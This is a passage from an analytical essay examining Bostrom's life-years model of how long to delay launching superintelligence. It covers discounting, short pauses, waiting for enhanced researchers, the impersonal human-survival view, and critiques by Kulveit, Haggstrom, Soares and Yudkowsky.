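| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls rather slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. The oddest result is in the top row, where launching immediately is still best under the model despite a 95% risk and no prospect of reducing it. This is because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, while a normal life offers only 40.

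### Discounting, quality and caution

Few people value the year 3300 as much as next year. Bostrom therefore tries a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. A life of 1,400 more years is then worth about 33 of today's years and an ordinary one about 18, which makes success less than twice as good as never launching, compared with 35 times as good without discounting. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If the risk stays at 50% forever, the best choice in the model is now never to launch.

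Discounting makes much less difference when the risk falls by 10% a year, raising the best wait only from 9.4 years to 11.3. The best wait drops to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When Bostrom allows for a typical degree of this caution, the best wait is 8.4 years.

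### Pausing after the system exists

So far, safety research in the model has advanced at a steady pace. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom adds the burst of progress he expects once the system exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, between 5% and 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

On those assumptions, the best pause is usually short. If the system existed today and carried a 50% risk, developers should wait between 1.3 and 4.1 years before releasing it, depending on how quickly safety research progresses after an initial burst. If the system were ten years away and safety research made moderate progress in the meantime, a pause of 1.3 years or less would be enough, whatever the starting risk.

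In this version of Bostrom's model, it is also better to build the system sooner. Suppose it is five years away, the risk is 50%, and safety research would reduce that by 5% a year until the system arrived. If developers could build it at once, their best course in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. A halt would instead add decades before the system is built, when Bostrom expects safety research to be slower.

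He chose these rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

### Waiting for better researchers

People who want to wait for enhanced researchers think the risk may instead hardly change for decades, then drop once more capable people have done the work. Bostrom doesn't calculate this case, and his rule can't handle it because it tests only whether the next short delay is worthwhile, which it never is while the risk is flat. His assumptions still allow a direct comparison between launching now and launching at the end of the wait.

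Suppose that the researchers need forty years and reduce the risk to 5%. The launch would then come in about 2066, which is optimistic, because even on the fast schedule, enhanced children would have less than a decade for the research. At a death rate of 1/40 a year, 37% of the people alive today would still be alive at the launch. People alive today would get an average of about 25 years of life before the launch and 490 after it, or 515 in all.

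Launching now would give them (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is less than 515 only if p is above about 63%. On this count, a forty-year wait makes sense for people who think superintelligence built today would probably kill everyone, but not for those who put the risk at 10% or 20%.

The threshold depends on Bostrom's other assumptions. It falls to 40% with the 3% discount rate, but rises back to 65% if life afterwards would also be twice as good. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 23%.

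The death rate he uses also makes long waits look worse than they are. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths among eight billion people). The average of 40 remaining years is about right, but real deaths are concentrated among the old, while in the model a child is as likely to die this year as an old person. Over forty years, 63% of the people now alive would die in the model, but in reality perhaps a third would. With a third, and assuming that those who died had lived another twenty years on average, the threshold falls from 63% to about 34%.

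Averages also hide a sharp conflict between the interests of young and old. A 20-year-old with a 90% chance of living to 60 should prefer the forty-year wait if the present risk is above 12%. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from launching now at any risk below 99%. Bostrom points out that the sick and the poor also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors launching sooner. He rejects the view that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from further years, under which the extra weight would not favor an earlier launch. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

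Another alternative to a long halt is to build the system and pause briefly before launching it. If safety research sped up as much as Bostrom assumes once the system existed, a pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half. Even a system that was certain to kill everyone if launched today would then have a 48% chance of going well, which is worth about 650 life-years. Waiting forty years yields 515, so the long wait would never be the best choice in life-years, however high the present risk. Anyone who defends it on behalf of people now alive therefore has to deny that studying the finished system would help nearly that much.

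### If what matters is human survival

The calculation is very different for anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future. On this impersonal view, the people who might live in later centuries count too, and they could vastly outnumber us. Each death during the wait is still a loss, but a tiny one compared with extinction. The main reason not to delay is then the risk that something else wipes out humanity first.

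Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this standpoint if they made extinction less likely. He also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, which balances the gain in safety against the background hazard, counting only extinction. Call that hazard h, and assume that a successful superintelligence would end it. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is highest when

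p = h/(k + h)

Nobody knows what h is. If it were 0.1% a year, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, nobody should launch until the risk had fallen to about 0.9%, which would take 38 years. When only the life-years of people now alive were counted, the best delay was 9.4 years.

The difference is even larger for the forty-year wait. With the same hazard, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving the wait and a 95% chance of surviving the launch, or 91% overall. Waiting is therefore better whenever the present risk is above about 9%.

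The next table gives the longest worthwhile wait on each view, assuming the researchers would eventually reduce the risk to 5%. It uses Bostrom's death rates and a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Risk if launched now | Counting life-years of people now alive | Counting only human survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 54 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 172 years |
| 50% | 27 years | 642 years |
| 80% | 67 years | 1,558 years |

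Much of the disagreement about a long halt is over which column to use. Scher and colleagues argue mostly from a 10% risk, which would justify waiting about half a century for humanity's sake but only two years for the sake of people now alive. Someone who already puts the risk at 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has no reason on either view to wait for people who would only reduce it to 5%.

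The background hazard matters a great deal in the right-hand column. If the hazard were 0.5% a year, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving the forty years, and the threshold would rise from 9% to 22%. Bostrom expects the hazard to grow as other dangerous technologies appear, and a halt would leave today's AI in use, including by people who want to make biological weapons. His short pause also compares better with launching at once in this column. If the pause halved the risk, the forty-year wait would be the better choice only if today's risk were above about 16%.

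### If the researchers are late or never come

These figures all assume that the researchers arrive on time and succeed. Large scientific projects are late far more often than early, and this one might not work at all. The table shows how high the present risk must be for waiting to be worthwhile under several kinds of uncertainty. In each case the risk is 5% if the researchers succeed.

| What happens | Life-years of people now alive | Human survival |
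|---|---|---|
| Success after 40 years | 63% | 9% |
| Success after 20 or 60 years, equally likely | 59% | 9% |
| Success after 40 or 80 years, equally likely | 74% | 11% |
| Even chance of success after 40 years; otherwise a launch then at today's risk | 76% | 12% |
| Even chance of success after 40 years; otherwise a permanent ban | 80% | 54% |

Uncertainty about when the researchers will finish does no harm if they are as likely to be early as late. It even helps slightly when counted in life-years, because finishing twenty years early saves more people than finishing twenty years late loses. Both thresholds rise if the researchers might finish late but not early, and rise further if they may fail altogether.

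The last row is the most worrying for people who support a halt for the sake of future generations. If a failed programme left the ban in place for good, and the background hazard never fell, something else would eventually destroy humanity. A wait that seemed worthwhile at a 9% risk would then need a 54% risk to justify it. This calculation is harsh, since a civilisation facing a hazard of 0.1% a year would last a thousand years on average and could lift the ban at any point. Still, supporters of a temporary halt should care a lot about whether it would really be temporary.

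A halt can also become more worthwhile as it proceeds. If the present risk is 50%, the longest worthwhile wait, measured in life-years, is 27 years, so a forty-year halt is not worth starting. After thirteen years only 27 remain, and continuing becomes the better choice, provided the researchers are on schedule. A government that counted only its living citizens might therefore refuse to begin a halt that its successors would be glad to have inherited. The remaining wait gets shorter each year the work stays on track, so the recommended date would not have to keep moving into the future, as one commenter on Bostrom's post feared.

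### Whose interests the model leaves out

In a comment on Bostrom's post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model ignores what most people want to happen after they die, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for younger relatives does favour waiting, but that people also have parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. These effects might roughly cancel for relatives who are already alive, but the argument doesn't cover great-grandchildren who are not yet born. Bostrom also accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

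Another commenter supposed that everyone would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, this lengthened the best wait from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect about a thousand years of life. By the same approach, somebody willing to give up half of their expected years should accept the forty-year wait if the present risk is above 26%, compared with 63% for somebody purely self-interested.

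It is unclear how strongly people care whether future generations exist. A third commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in plain terms. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. But people who care less about future generations can still care whether there will be any, and the model assumes they are indifferent to this.

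A more disturbing objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. On the second reading, killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile under the model if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The commenter who noticed this thought almost everyone would find it horrible. The commenter also argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because if 97% of people died, the survivors could at least have descendants.

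Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers were the same. Both replies are reasonable, but in the first he concedes the main point, that adding up life-years cannot by itself determine which risks are acceptable. The later versions of the model are more cautious but still add up life-years.

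The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out whether people agree to the gamble. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only existing people mattered. Haggstrom dreads policymakers taking the paper literally.

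The omission of consent is important, but consent is a problem for both sides. A worldwide halt would also decide the fate of people who had not agreed to it, including patients with no other hope of a cure. A vote would probably favour waiting, at least in the United States, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll.

The accusation of motte-and-bailey is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in his title and again near the start. He told commenters that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered and regards it as one part of a more complex view. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and admits that he picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". But when he concludes that superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition, he does not repeat that he is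 counting only existing people. He also published only the half of his planned analysis that is more favourable to speed, and left the other half, on human survival, for future work that he says might never be done.

The model also leaves out some bad outcomes for people alive now. It assumes that everyone shares in the longer lives, although a few rich people or countries might keep the treatments for themselves. It also omits futures worse than death, such as one where a small group uses an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Including either possibility would make an early launch less attractive.

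### Keeping people alive in the meantime

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky deny that a halt would sacrifice the sick. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But a delay would lead to more deaths only if superintelligence would have saved people, and they expect it to kill them. They argue that sick and dying people probably have better odds under a halt, with medical research, narrow AI tools to speed it up, and brain preservation for those who can't wait. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

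This argument is convincing if superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. It is less convincing if the risk is 20%, because a dying patient would then have an 80% chance of rescue. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares would need the alternatives to work very well, and soon.

If brain preservation let future medicine revive half of the people who died during the forty years, the threshold would fall from 63% to 33%. Bostrom thinks there is at least a decent chance that present methods already preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone signs up for them. So almost everyone who died in the near future would be lost even if the methods worked.

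Better medicine would help more people, because patients already want it. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would be a good reason to postpone superintelligence, perhaps by fifty years, even if the treatment was only on its way. One commenter complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same delays would apply to some of a superintelligence's cures, although in his model death rates fall on the day it launches.

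Even partial medical success would greatly reduce the life-years lost to a long halt. If medicine halved the death rate for the whole forty years, waiting would save more life-years than it lost at any present risk above 40%. If deaths fell by 90% after the first five years, the threshold would be 21%. The MIRI draft allows narrow medical AI, so a government could ban superintelligence while putting far more money into research on ageing.
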